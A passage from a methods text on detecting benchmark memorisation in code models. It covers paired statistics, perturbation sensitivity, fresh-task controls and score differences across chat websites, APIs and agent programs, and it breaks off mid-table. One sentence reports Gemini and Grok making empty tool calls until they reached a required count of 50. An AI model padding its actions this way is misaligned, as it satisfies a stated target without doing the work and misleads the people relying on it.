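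Collecting more answers per case still makes the score more precise, up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases. With K answers per case, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from differences between the cases.

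Comparing two wordings of the same cases removes much of the remaining uncertainty, because a case that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the other. In Miller's example, if rewording made no difference to any case, the standard error of the drop on 200 cases would be about 4.1 points with one answer to each wording of each case, and 1.8 points with five.

### Four measures of change

| Measure | Calculation |
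|---|---|
| Average drop | Original pass rate minus the average pass rate of the variants |
| Spread across templates | Highest pass rate minus the lowest, over all templates |
| Flip rate | Share of cases whose outcome differs between the original and the variant |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Largest fall in performance between neighbouring levels of change |

The average drop is the easiest to interpret, but gains on some cases can cancel losses on others.

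The spread shows how much a published score depends on the choice of template. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Messing found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% with four prompt variants, a spread of 1.4 points. The spread tends to grow as the evaluator adds templates, even if their scores differ only by chance, so the evaluator needs to report the number of templates with it.

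The flip rate counts changes in both directions and should always appear next to the rate from the null test. If the evaluator has several answers per case, a change in the case's pass rate is more informative than a flip. For example, a drop from five passes out of five to three out of five would not count as a flip if the evaluator scored each case by majority.

Perturbation sensitivity requires a series of prompts that depart further and further from the original. Let P₀ be the model's average performance on the original and P₁ to P₅ its performance at five increasing levels of change, with higher numbers meaning better performance. Then

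sensitivity = max (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁), for k = 0 to 4.

*Learned or Memorized?* uses this version in its algorithm. The paper also prints a formula that uses the distance between the model's answer and the reference answer. A smaller distance is better, so subtracting in the same order would select the largest improvement instead of the largest fall.

Two invented cases show what the measure responds to:

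| | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | P₅ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gradual fall | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Performance falls by 0.9 in both. The measure rests on the hypothesis that a model relying on recall fails abruptly once the prompt stops matching the memorised text, while a model relying on understanding gets worse gradually. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's ability to continue a Shakespeare poem collapsed after small changes to the text, but its performance on a recent BBC article declined more slowly.

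Because the formula takes the largest of five differences, chance alone raises the sensitivity. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a case at every level, and the evaluator grades three answers per level as pass or fail. The sensitivity will average about 0.5 even though the wording has no effect. Grading more answers per level reduces this upward bias, but repeating the whole procedure and averaging the results does not, because each repetition has the same bias. A model that fails a case at every level has a sensitivity of 0, which is why *Learned or Memorized?* recommends reporting sensitivity together with ordinary performance.

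### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model attempts 200 public benchmark cases once with the original wording and once after rewording.

| | Solved after rewording | Not solved after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original | 124 | 26 | 150 |
| Not solved with the original | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The model failed 26 cases it had previously passed and passed 8 it had previously failed. Its pass rate therefore fell from 75% to 66%, a drop of (26 − 8)/200, or 9 percentage points. The flip rate is 34/200, or 17%.

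To find the uncertainty, the evaluator gives each lost case a difference of 1, each gained case −1 and every other case 0. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √( (34/200 − 0.09²) / 199 ) ≈ 0.0285,

or 2.85 points. The 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 2.85, which runs from about 3.4 to 14.6 points.

McNemar's test asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. With b cases lost and c gained, it calculates

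χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 8)² / (26 + 8) ≈ 9.53,

which gives p of about 0.002. If rewording had no effect, each flipped case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. An exact calculation, which is safer with few flips, gives about 0.003.

The test does not use the 166 cases that did not flip. An evaluator who had only the two pass rates would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of cases, and the interval would then run from 0.1 to 17.9 points, barely excluding zero. Published results should therefore include the outcome of every case. With more flips, such as 50 cases lost and 32 gained, the drop would still be 9 points, but p would rise to about 0.047.

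When the model answers each case several times, the evaluator replaces the 1, 0 and −1 with differences in pass rate. If the model solved a case in five of five attempts before rewording and three of five after, the difference is 0.4. The evaluator then calculates the confidence interval from the 200 differences in the same way.

### More cases, more wordings or more answers

A confidence interval also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction made in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST. The interval in the worked example is for the wider population. If the evaluator cares only about those 200 cases, the only uncertainty is in the model's answers, and repeated runs can make it as small as the budget allows.

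Neither kind of interval covers the choice of wording. The example used one rewording, and another might have produced a drop of 5 points or 12. In simplified form, Messing's model of the error in an average score is

variance = C/N + W/V + I/(NV) + A/(NVR).

Here N is the number of cases, V the number of wordings and R the number of answers to each wording of each case. C, W and A are the variation between cases, wordings and repeated answers, and I is the extent to which different wordings suit different cases. Adding cases does not reduce W/V. An evaluator who uses thousands of cases but only one paraphrase can therefore report a narrow interval even though a second paraphrase would give a score outside it.

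The best use of a limited budget depends on which source of variance is largest. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times that of a design that used a small pilot study to choose between questions, wordings and repeats. But an evaluator who has already used every case in a coding benchmark can't add more, and coding agents vary more from run to run than models answering multiple-choice questions.

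Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeats are worth more when the aim is to compare two conditions. Across many benchmarks, chance in the answers usually contributed more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. In one comparison of two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, it contributed about six times as much, measured in standard errors. Wang also estimates the smallest difference that would be significant on HumanEval, for models that solve about half of its problems:

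| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate pass rates, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate pass rates, many answers | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, many answers | 2 to 4 points |

These figures come from comparisons between models, but the hard cases should overlap at least as much between two wordings given to one model.

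Testing several variants also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one is significant when nothing has changed is about 23%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01 here. The p-value of 0.002 in the worked example would still be significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, instead fits one statistical model to all the results at once. With only two conditions, this approach reduces to Miller's paired method. The paper compares several language models, but the same calculation works for prompt variants. *evalci* (2026), a standalone Python library, performs the paired, clustered and multiple-comparison calculations.

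### Sensitivity on 19 coding benchmarks

*Learned or Memorized?* measured perturbation sensitivity for eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. The models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, were DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder, CodeLlama, Codestral, OpenCoder, WizardCoder and Magicoder. The paper's "StarCoder" appears to be StarCoder2, since it was trained on The Stack v2.

For benchmarks that ask for code from a description, a language model called BART paraphrased each description five times, and the researchers ordered the paraphrases by their distance from the original. For benchmarks that supply code, they replaced variable names with random ones at five levels, replacing more names at each level. Each model answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the sensitivities.

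| Task | Benchmarks | Change | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | HumanEval, MBPP, APPS, LBPP, CodeContest, XLCost | Paraphrase | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Writing tests | BigCodeBench, TestEval, QuixBugs | Renaming | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Fixing bugs | Defects4J | Renaming | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Fixing bugs | QuixBugs, ConDefects | Renaming | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Finding security flaws | CVEFixes | Renaming | Below 0.1 |
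| Finding security flaws | VulDetectBench, VulnPatchPairs, Devign, ReVeal, DiverseVul | Renaming | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Describing code | CodeSearchNet, TLCodeSum | Renaming | Below 0.3 |

StarCoder was the clearest exception among the code-writing results. Its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far above that of the other models and above its own scores on other code-writing benchmarks. The paper lists APPS among StarCoder's training data, so a high score there is expected. But the training data also included CodeContest, another collection of contest problems, and StarCoder's score on it did not stand out in the same way.

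Across the models, sensitivity was higher on MBPP than on the other code-writing benchmarks. In one MBPP problem, StarCoder's code passed the tests with the original description and with a light paraphrase, but crashed with a heavier one. Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama had the lowest sensitivity on code writing.

The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, surprised the researchers because both are old, public and widely suspected of leaking into training data. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to generalise from this material, but acknowledge that renaming may be too small a change to stop models from recalling some memorised cases.

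Comparisons between rows of the table are safest where the task and the kind of change are the same, as with Defects4J and ConDefects. The gap between writing code and writing tests is harder to interpret because the researchers paraphrased descriptions for code writing and renamed variables for test writing, and one step of paraphrasing may not be as large as one step of renaming. The upward bias from chance may also differ between benchmarks, since it is greatest on cases that a model solves about half the time.

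### Reworded multiple-choice questions

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of rewording alone, on two benchmarks from outside coding, MMLU and GPQA, the latter a smaller set of difficult science questions. Its method, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, uses another language model to reword each question and leaves the answer options unchanged. It then applies McNemar's test to the questions that the tested model answered correctly only before or only after the rewording.

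The researchers tested 32 models on MMLU. Of the 27 open models, 22 did significantly worse on questions reworded by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 20 did significantly worse on questions reworded by a DeepSeek model. The researchers tested the five OpenAI models only on Claude's version, and all five did significantly worse. The open models' scores fell by an average of 2.15% with Claude's rewording and 1.87% with DeepSeek's, relative to their scores on the original questions. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35% correct, a drop of 2.2 points, or 2.44% in relative terms.

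Such small drops are significant because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If 17% of the outcomes flipped, as in the worked example, a drop of 0.7 points would be significant on MMLU, but on a benchmark with 200 cases the drop would have to be 6 points. A coding evaluator who finds no significant change on 200 cases therefore can't rule out a drop as large as the ones in this study.

Among the open models, larger and more accurate ones tended to lose more accuracy. Part of this pattern arises because models that score near chance have little room to fall. Llama-1B scored 28% on the original questions, only three points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

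Some of the published figures also need checking before anyone reuses them. The paper reports that Gemma-4B's accuracy fell 12 points after Claude's rewording, from 66.73% to 54.78%, but it also reports 222 correct answers lost, which is a drop of less than 2 points.

The researchers checked the rewordings with a language model, which found errors in 1% to 2% of them, and reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU questions by hand. Still, one of the paper's own examples changes the mathematics, from dividing 7 by the reciprocal of a number to dividing 7 by the number itself. The average drops were about 2%, so even a few mistakes like this could account for a noticeable part of the result.

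## Deciding what a changed or unchanged score means

A statistical test can show that rewording changed a score, but not why. A score can drop because the model was recalling answers to the original questions, or because it is sensitive to wording, even on questions it has never seen. Evaluators often assume the first explanation, and take a steady score to mean that the model can do the task. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, paraphrased multiple-choice science questions for two small models and took the resulting drop as a sign of "residual memorization/brittleness", which combines the two explanations.

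### What else can lower a score

A score may change because the model is sensitive to wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,500 problems in mathematics and general knowledge, with about 20 rewordings of each. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of the hardest set in the original wording, but 46.6% in at least one wording. Recall of the published answers can't explain these gains, because the model had failed the same problems in their published form. Rewording can therefore also lower a score for reasons unrelated to recall.

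Rewording mostly lowers strong models' scores because they have little room to improve. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The second figure exaggerates the effect because a problem counts as unsolved after a single failure in about 20 attempts. Some of the rewordings may also be faulty. In one problem, a book is 5 mm thinner than another, but the reworded version turns this fact into a question about how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which may have been correct.

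Missing knowledge can also cause a drop, as *Learned or Memorized?* acknowledges. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) made the descriptions in HumanEval vaguer and renamed the functions. For example, `intersperse`, which puts a number between every two items of a list, became `place_between`. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the original problems, 96.3% with vaguer descriptions and the original names, and 89.0% when the names changed too. The original names may have triggered recall, but a programmer can also infer from `intersperse` what the function should do, and a model could use that hint without having seen the problem before.

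A variant may also be harder, or leave out something that the tests check. When Akli and colleagues deleted one requirement from each HumanEval description, the scores of ten models fell by an average of 11.8 points. The models had less information, as they did with the shortened requests in *RealSWE*, so this drop is not evidence of recall.

### How far format alone moves a coding score

A coding score can change considerably even when the problem text stays the same. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five older OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of three output formats (plain code, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior developer) and three levels of urgency, the highest of which threatened the model with losing its job. Each model answered each problem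 once per prompt, and its score was the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8 | 70.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 75.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2 | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 90.9 |
| o3-mini | 59.8 | 59.8 | 91.5 |

Some of this spread is chance, because the table shows the best and worst of 27 scores. GPT-4.1's range of 6.1 points is only 10 problems. Output format alone had a smaller effect. Averaged over the other settings, GPT-4o mini scored 75.4% with JSON and 82.0% with XML, while GPT-4.1 stayed between 88.2% and 89.2% in all three formats.

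GPT-4o did best with a prompt that asked for care and accuracy, and worst with one that gave it a developer persona and asked for JSON. The odds ratio that Jadhav and colleagues report implies that 25 problems went from pass to fail between these two prompts and 4 went from fail to pass. McNemar's test gives p below 0.001, which is too small because the researchers picked the two prompts after seeing the scores. But an evaluator who happened to use the first prompt as the original and the second as the variant would have found a highly significant drop of 12.8 points, even though the problems were the same.

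Sometimes a model's answer is correct but the grading program can't read it. Jadhav and colleagues found that models often write line breaks inside JSON in a form that brings the pass rate close to zero unless it is corrected. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured this problem on question-answering tasks. When the prompt asked for strict JSON, Phi-4 put a code-block marker in front of 85.3% of its answers. The grader could read only 2.8% of all Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Such failures might also explain o3-mini's low score with the plain prompt, although Jadhav and colleagues attribute it to the way the model reasons. An evaluator should keep the raw answers and report how many the grader couldn't read under each prompt.

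### Recall that survives rewording

A steady score doesn't prove ability either. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote HumanEval prompts as programmers in different moods might phrase them and tested 14 models on them. They found no significant correlation between stability and performance, though 14 models are too few to rule out a fairly strong one.

An average can also stay the same while many individual results change. Akli and colleagues made the same kind of changes to 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new problems, and scores fell by only 0.2 points on average. But the average model failed 43 problems it had previously solved and solved 41 it had previously failed. The researchers suggest that some original wordings had triggered memorised but wrong solutions, which would mean that removing recall can raise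 a score. They point to 69 problems on which at least two models improved, but this is weak evidence because about 60 would be expected if the improvements were scattered at random.

Experiments that deliberately expose a model to benchmark problems give better evidence that it can still recall a problem after rewording. In their 2023 study of rephrased samples, Yang and colleagues trained two CodeLlama models on altered versions of HumanEval and measured the percentage of the original problems each model solved.

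| Extra training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Original problems | 100 | 100 |
| Rewritten in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

Even training on the C versions, which share little text with a Python answer, raised scores by 12 to 13 points. Learning from one version evidently helped the models with another. But Yang and colleagues did not test the models on similar problems left out of the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice with HumanEval's style of problem. Such practice helped Olmo 3 on MBPP problems that were not in its extra training.

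*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates recall from practice by using tasks that each depend on a private fact a model can learn only in training. In one type of task, a Python function must keep the records whose value is at least a threshold. The model is given a meaningless key and four possible thresholds, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and has to choose the one that a private registry assigns to that key. A program inserts the choice into the function and runs the function on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks for which one choice passes every check and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them. A model that hasn't seen the registry entry can only guess, so it will be right about 25% of the time.

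Half of these 2,048 tasks are in Python and half are for the database system SQLite. Singh calls them families because each comes in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a structural renaming, which changes the names of data fields or database tables, for example from `score` to `rating`.

Singh divided the families into two halves and, for each type of task, trained two copies of each model, one on the registry entries for the first half and the other on those for the second. Each family therefore has one score from a copy that saw its answer and one from a copy that did not. The exposure effect is the difference between these two scores. Both copies had the same amount of training and attempted the same families, so neither practice nor difficulty can explain the difference.

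The experiment produced 589,824 answers, including some from the models without the extra training. The table gives the exposure effects in percentage points.

| Model and task type | Original wording | Paraphrase | Structural renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
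| Mean | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 |

The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for every model, task type and wording. With the original wording, the copies that hadn't seen the answers scored between 24.65% and 25.01%, which is what guessing would give. The part of a score above that level is recall, and paraphrasing removed almost none of it. An evaluator who saw no change after paraphrasing these tasks and concluded that the model was not using recall would have been wrong for both models and both task types.

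However, this design makes recall unusually likely to survive paraphrasing, because the key is the same in all three versions and half of the training examples contained only an instruction, the key, the choices and the answer. The trained copies could answer without using anything the paraphrase changed. Most benchmark cases have no such key, although a case number or a distinctive function name may work in a similar way. In the *DyCodeEval* experiment, moving leaked problems to new settings removed all the benefit of the leak. How much recall survives probably depends on which cues the rewording leaves in place.

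These effect sizes also don't apply to ordinary leakage, because Singh deliberately fine-tuned the models, showing them each answer 64 times, and had them choose from four options instead of writing code. The strength of the added training and the temperature differed between rows of the table. Singh trained only one copy of each model per arm and task type, so the confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

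### When sensitivity and leakage disagree

If perturbation sensitivity measured recall, it should be highest on leaked benchmarks. The results in *Learned or Memorized?* do not follow this pattern consistently.

| Benchmark | Evidence about leakage | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| APPS (StarCoder only) | In the model's stated training data | About 0.8 |
| Defects4J | 80% of its source projects are in The Stack | 0.2 to 0.4 |
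| ConDefects | Its developers built it to avoid leakage | About 0.7 |

StarCoder on APPS is the case that fits best, because known leakage and high sensitivity agree.

Defects4J is an exception because it has low sensitivity despite strong signs of leakage. When Ramos and colleagues gave codegen-multi the opening lines of one corrected function from the benchmark, it wrote the next dozen lines exactly, including a comment. That model is old and *Learned or Memorized?* did not test it, but Defects4J was also the most predictable of the five bug benchmarks for every newer model that Ramos and colleagues examined.

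*Learned or Memorized?* suggests a reason for the low sensitivity other than generalisation. Models may have seen the code in Defects4J so many times that they can still recall it after small changes, and would fail only after larger ones. Making larger changes to both Defects4J and fresh Java bugs would help distinguish the two explanations. If models are recalling Defects4J, their performance should at some point fall more sharply on it than on the fresh bugs.

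If the duplication explanation is right, a score that changes little could mean either real skill or very strong memorisation. It would indicate neither if the models rarely fixed the bugs at all.

The high sensitivity on ConDefects may have nothing to do with leakage. The paper's explanation is that the benchmark's bugs require more understanding of the surrounding code. But ConDefects may still have leaked into training data, because it came out in 2023 and several of the tested models date from 2024. Sensitivity scores alone therefore aren't enough to rank benchmarks by how much they have leaked.

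### Giving fresh tasks the same rewording

To separate recall from the other explanations, an evaluator can apply the same rewording to fresh tasks. The model can't recall their solutions, so any drop there must have another cause. The quantity of interest is the extra drop on the public cases:

extra drop = (public original − public reworded) − (fresh original − fresh reworded)

| Public score | Fresh score | Most likely reading |
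|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls about as much | The model is sensitive to wording, or the variants are harder |
| Falls | Stays the same | Recall or familiarity with the public material contributed |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model isn't using recall, or this rewording doesn't disturb it |
| Stays the same | Falls | Recall may be protecting the public score |

A test without fresh tasks would miss the last possibility and treat the steady public score as reassuring.

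The comparison is fair only if, without leakage, the rewording would affect both sets equally. Akli and colleagues' results show how a poor match between the sets could mislead. Vaguer wording and new names lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 7.1 points on HumanEval, which is old and widely copied, but by only 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Adding typing and formatting errors lowered them by 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. Recall could explain the larger drops on HumanEval, but the researchers offer another explanation. HumanEval's descriptions are short, while LiveCodeBench problems also specify input limits, the input format and several worked examples, which a model can use if the description becomes vague.

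Vaguer wording removed about 10% of the models' original score on HumanEval and less than 1% on LiveCodeBench. Because these are percentages of the original scores, the models' much lower scores on LiveCodeBench don't explain the difference. The two benchmarks also differ in age, structure and difficulty, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from leakage. Good controls for HumanEval would be new, short function descriptions of similar difficulty, reworded by the same program with the same instructions.

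The invented example from the previous section can now include a control. On the 200 public cases, the pass rate fell from 75% to 66%, with 26 cases lost and 8 gained. The same model also attempts 200 fresh tasks before and after the same kind of rewording:

| | Solved after rewording | Not solved after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original | 99 | 21 | 120 |
| Not solved with the original | 9 | 71 | 80 |
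| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The fresh pass rate fell from 60% to 54%, a drop of 6 points with a standard error of 2.71. The public cases fell by 9 points with a standard error of 2.85, so the extra drop is 3 points. Because the two sets contain different tasks, their squared standard errors add up:

SE = √(2.85² + 2.71²) ≈ 3.93.

The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 3.93, or about −4.7 to 10.7 points. The 9-point drop had a p-value of 0.002, so without the control it might have looked like strong evidence of recall. But a drop two thirds as large also appeared on the control tasks, which the model can't have memorised, and chance could easily explain the remaining 3 points.

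Testing each drop separately and comparing the p-values is a mistake. The drop on fresh tasks here has a p-value of about 0.03. If the model had lost 20 fresh tasks and gained 10, the p-value would have been about 0.07. An evaluator might then report a significant drop on public cases but not on fresh tasks, which would look like recall. But the drop on public cases would be only 4 points larger, and the confidence interval for that difference would still include zero.

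The result also depends on how the evaluator measures the drop. Relative to its original value, the pass rate fell 12% on the public cases and 10% on the fresh tasks. If rewording removes a fixed share of a model's successes, a 10% loss would account for 7.5 points of the 9-point drop on the public cases, and recall could explain only the remaining 1.5. The evaluator should choose between points and percentages before seeing the results, and look for fresh tasks on which the model's original score is similar to its score on the public cases.

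### How many fresh tasks the control needs

Detecting a 3-point extra drop takes far more than 200 cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 0.05 level, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

cases, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the change per case in the two sets. In the example these are 0.162 and 0.146, and d is 0.03, so n is about 2,700. That is more than five times the size of SWE-bench Verified. The number falls quickly for larger effects, to about 670 cases per set for 6 points and 240 for 10 points.

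Fresh tasks are usually scarcer than old ones. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science code, takes its 1,000 tasks from Stack Overflow questions, of which 904 date from before June 2024 and only 96 from after. Pass rates were slightly lower on the newer tasks, but the paper treats this as only a rough check because there are so few of them. The newest models it tests have probably also trained on material from after June 2024. The paper compares scores on old and new tasks but does not measure the effect of rewording them. If an evaluator reworded all 1,000 tasks and got the same variances as in the example, the confidence interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate. That is no narrower than with 200 tasks in each set, because the small fresh set accounts for most of the uncertainty.

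Repeated answers can reduce the number of fresh tasks an evaluator has to find. At best, if all the changes between pass and fail came from chance in the model's answers, five answers to each wording would reduce the number from 2,700 tasks per set to about 540, though the total number of answers would stay the same. Repeated answers help less if some tasks really are easier in one wording than the other.

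## Repeating the experiment through another interface

A result from one interface may depend on that interface's settings, so researchers sometimes run the same cases through another. They also do this because benchmark scores often come from an API, while most people use a chat website or a coding tool. A second interface can show whether the result also appears there, but it is a poor test of whether the model remembers the answers, because both interfaces usually use the same model.

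Besides chat websites and APIs, evaluators use developer playgrounds, editor plug-ins and agent programs. A playground is a web page where programmers can try a model and change settings such as temperature. An editor plug-in sends code to the model from the files a programmer is working on. An agent program lets the model read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps.

### What can differ

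Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list the stages at which a chat website and an API can treat the same prompt differently. These are the main ones:

| What can differ | Chat website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider adds its own text before the prompt | None by default |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The provider chooses them | The evaluator can set many of them |
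| Model version | A name in a menu, with no exact version | Often a dated name |
| Tools | The website may search the web unasked | Off unless the evaluator turns them on |
| Memory | Earlier chats and the user's saved instructions | Only what the request contains |
| Output processing | Formatting, citations and possibly filters | Raw text |

A model can also fail in one agent program and succeed in another for reasons unrelated to programming skill or memory. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that showing line numbers in files helped most models but confused Grok. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls made Claude more likely to check its work, but Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50.

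### The same weights hold the same memories

A model stores any benchmark solutions it memorises in its weights, the numbers set during training, so it can recall them through any interface that uses those weights. Suppose a model can work out 90 of 200 benchmark cases and recalls the answers to another 40. It may well score 65% both on the chat website and through the API, although it would have scored only 45% without the leak. Matching scores show that the result is reproducible and does not depend on one interface's settings, but they do not rule out recall.

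If the scores differ, the cause could be anything in the table above. A lower score on the website could mean that the model had hidden instructions to keep its answers short, or that the grading program couldn't read the website's formatting. The website may also run a different version of the model, with different weights.

Testing another company's model does not remove the problem of data leakage, since developers collect much of the same public code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found memorised cases in models from three companies. If two such models do well on the benchmark, both may be relying on the same leaked data.

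The interface matters for recall probes because a website's hidden instructions or filters may stop a model from reciting text that it would produce through an API. Some APIs also let the evaluator write the opening words of the reply, as OpenAI did with Gemini. An evaluator who fails to extract a solution on a website should try the API before drawing any conclusion.

### ChatGPT through two interfaces in 2023

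In February and March 2023, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions about spatial reasoning, not coding, on both the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's playground (*Dialectical language model evaluation*, 2023). In the playground they set the temperature to 0 and gave no extra instructions, but they could not find out what settings the website used.

GPT-3.5 gave 19 fully correct answers through each interface, and GPT-4 gave 30 through each. Comparing only these totals would miss differences on individual questions. On the website, GPT-3.5 wrongly said that a larger circle could fit entirely inside a smaller one, while in the playground it answered correctly. On a question about a toy car that passes behind a sofa, it was right on the website and wrong in the playground.

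Cohn and Hernández-Orallo found the website's answers longer and apparently more variable. They tried to reproduce its behaviour in the playground with instructions such as "Explain your answer with examples", but did not fully succeed. The study can't show what caused the differences on individual questions. The researchers graded the answers themselves and did not measure how often each interface would change its answer if asked again. They also asked many questions within a longer conversation, so one odd reply could affect the next.

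### Seven chatbots and their APIs in 2026

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger and better controlled comparison between March and May 2026. They tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, none of them for coding. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and the mathematics set GSM8K. The other three measure social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. To limit the number of website queries, the researchers used 858 selected questions from the first six benchmarks and samples from the other three.

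The researchers sent identical prompts to each website and the closest matching API, five times per question. Every website query started in a new chat, and each of the five trials used a fresh browser profile. They turned off memory and, where they could, tools. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they added an instruction not to use it. To guard against model updates, their program waited until every session was ready and then submitted all the prompts within seconds of each other. They removed the websites' formatting and graded all the answers the same way.

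Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than on the websites, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Results were also more consistent through the APIs, where two runs of a question had a 96.9% chance of being both right or both wrong, compared with 94.8% on the websites.

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Repeat agreement, API | Repeat agreement, website |
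|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

A few large gaps account for much of the average. The gap was about 12 points on the sycophancy benchmark and averaged about 2.4 on the other eight. On the language benchmark WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. But GPT 5.3 Instant did better on the website on three benchmarks. In consistency, the two ChatGPT systems had larger gaps than the other five, which averaged only about 1 point.

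The systems' rankings also depended on the interface. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by website score. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where API scores all fell between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the factual benchmark, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Small leads on a benchmark that every system nearly solves are therefore unlikely to carry over to another interface.

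To look for the cause, the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the API prompts for five of the systems. This lowered repeat agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' level. The accuracy gap, measured without regard to direction, barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date. Changing the sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy in tests on two of the benchmarks, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests.

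Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each website ran the same model version as its API, so different weights might explain some of the gap. The study also doesn't show how large the gap would be for code. It does show that an evaluator can copy every visible setting and still get a different score, so a gap like this on a coding benchmark would not be evidence of recall.

### The same model in three agent programs

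For coding, a comparison of agent programs is more relevant. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public cases in SWE-Bench Pro, then ran three models on the remaining 642 cases in three agent programs. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The figures are percentages of cases solved.

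| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
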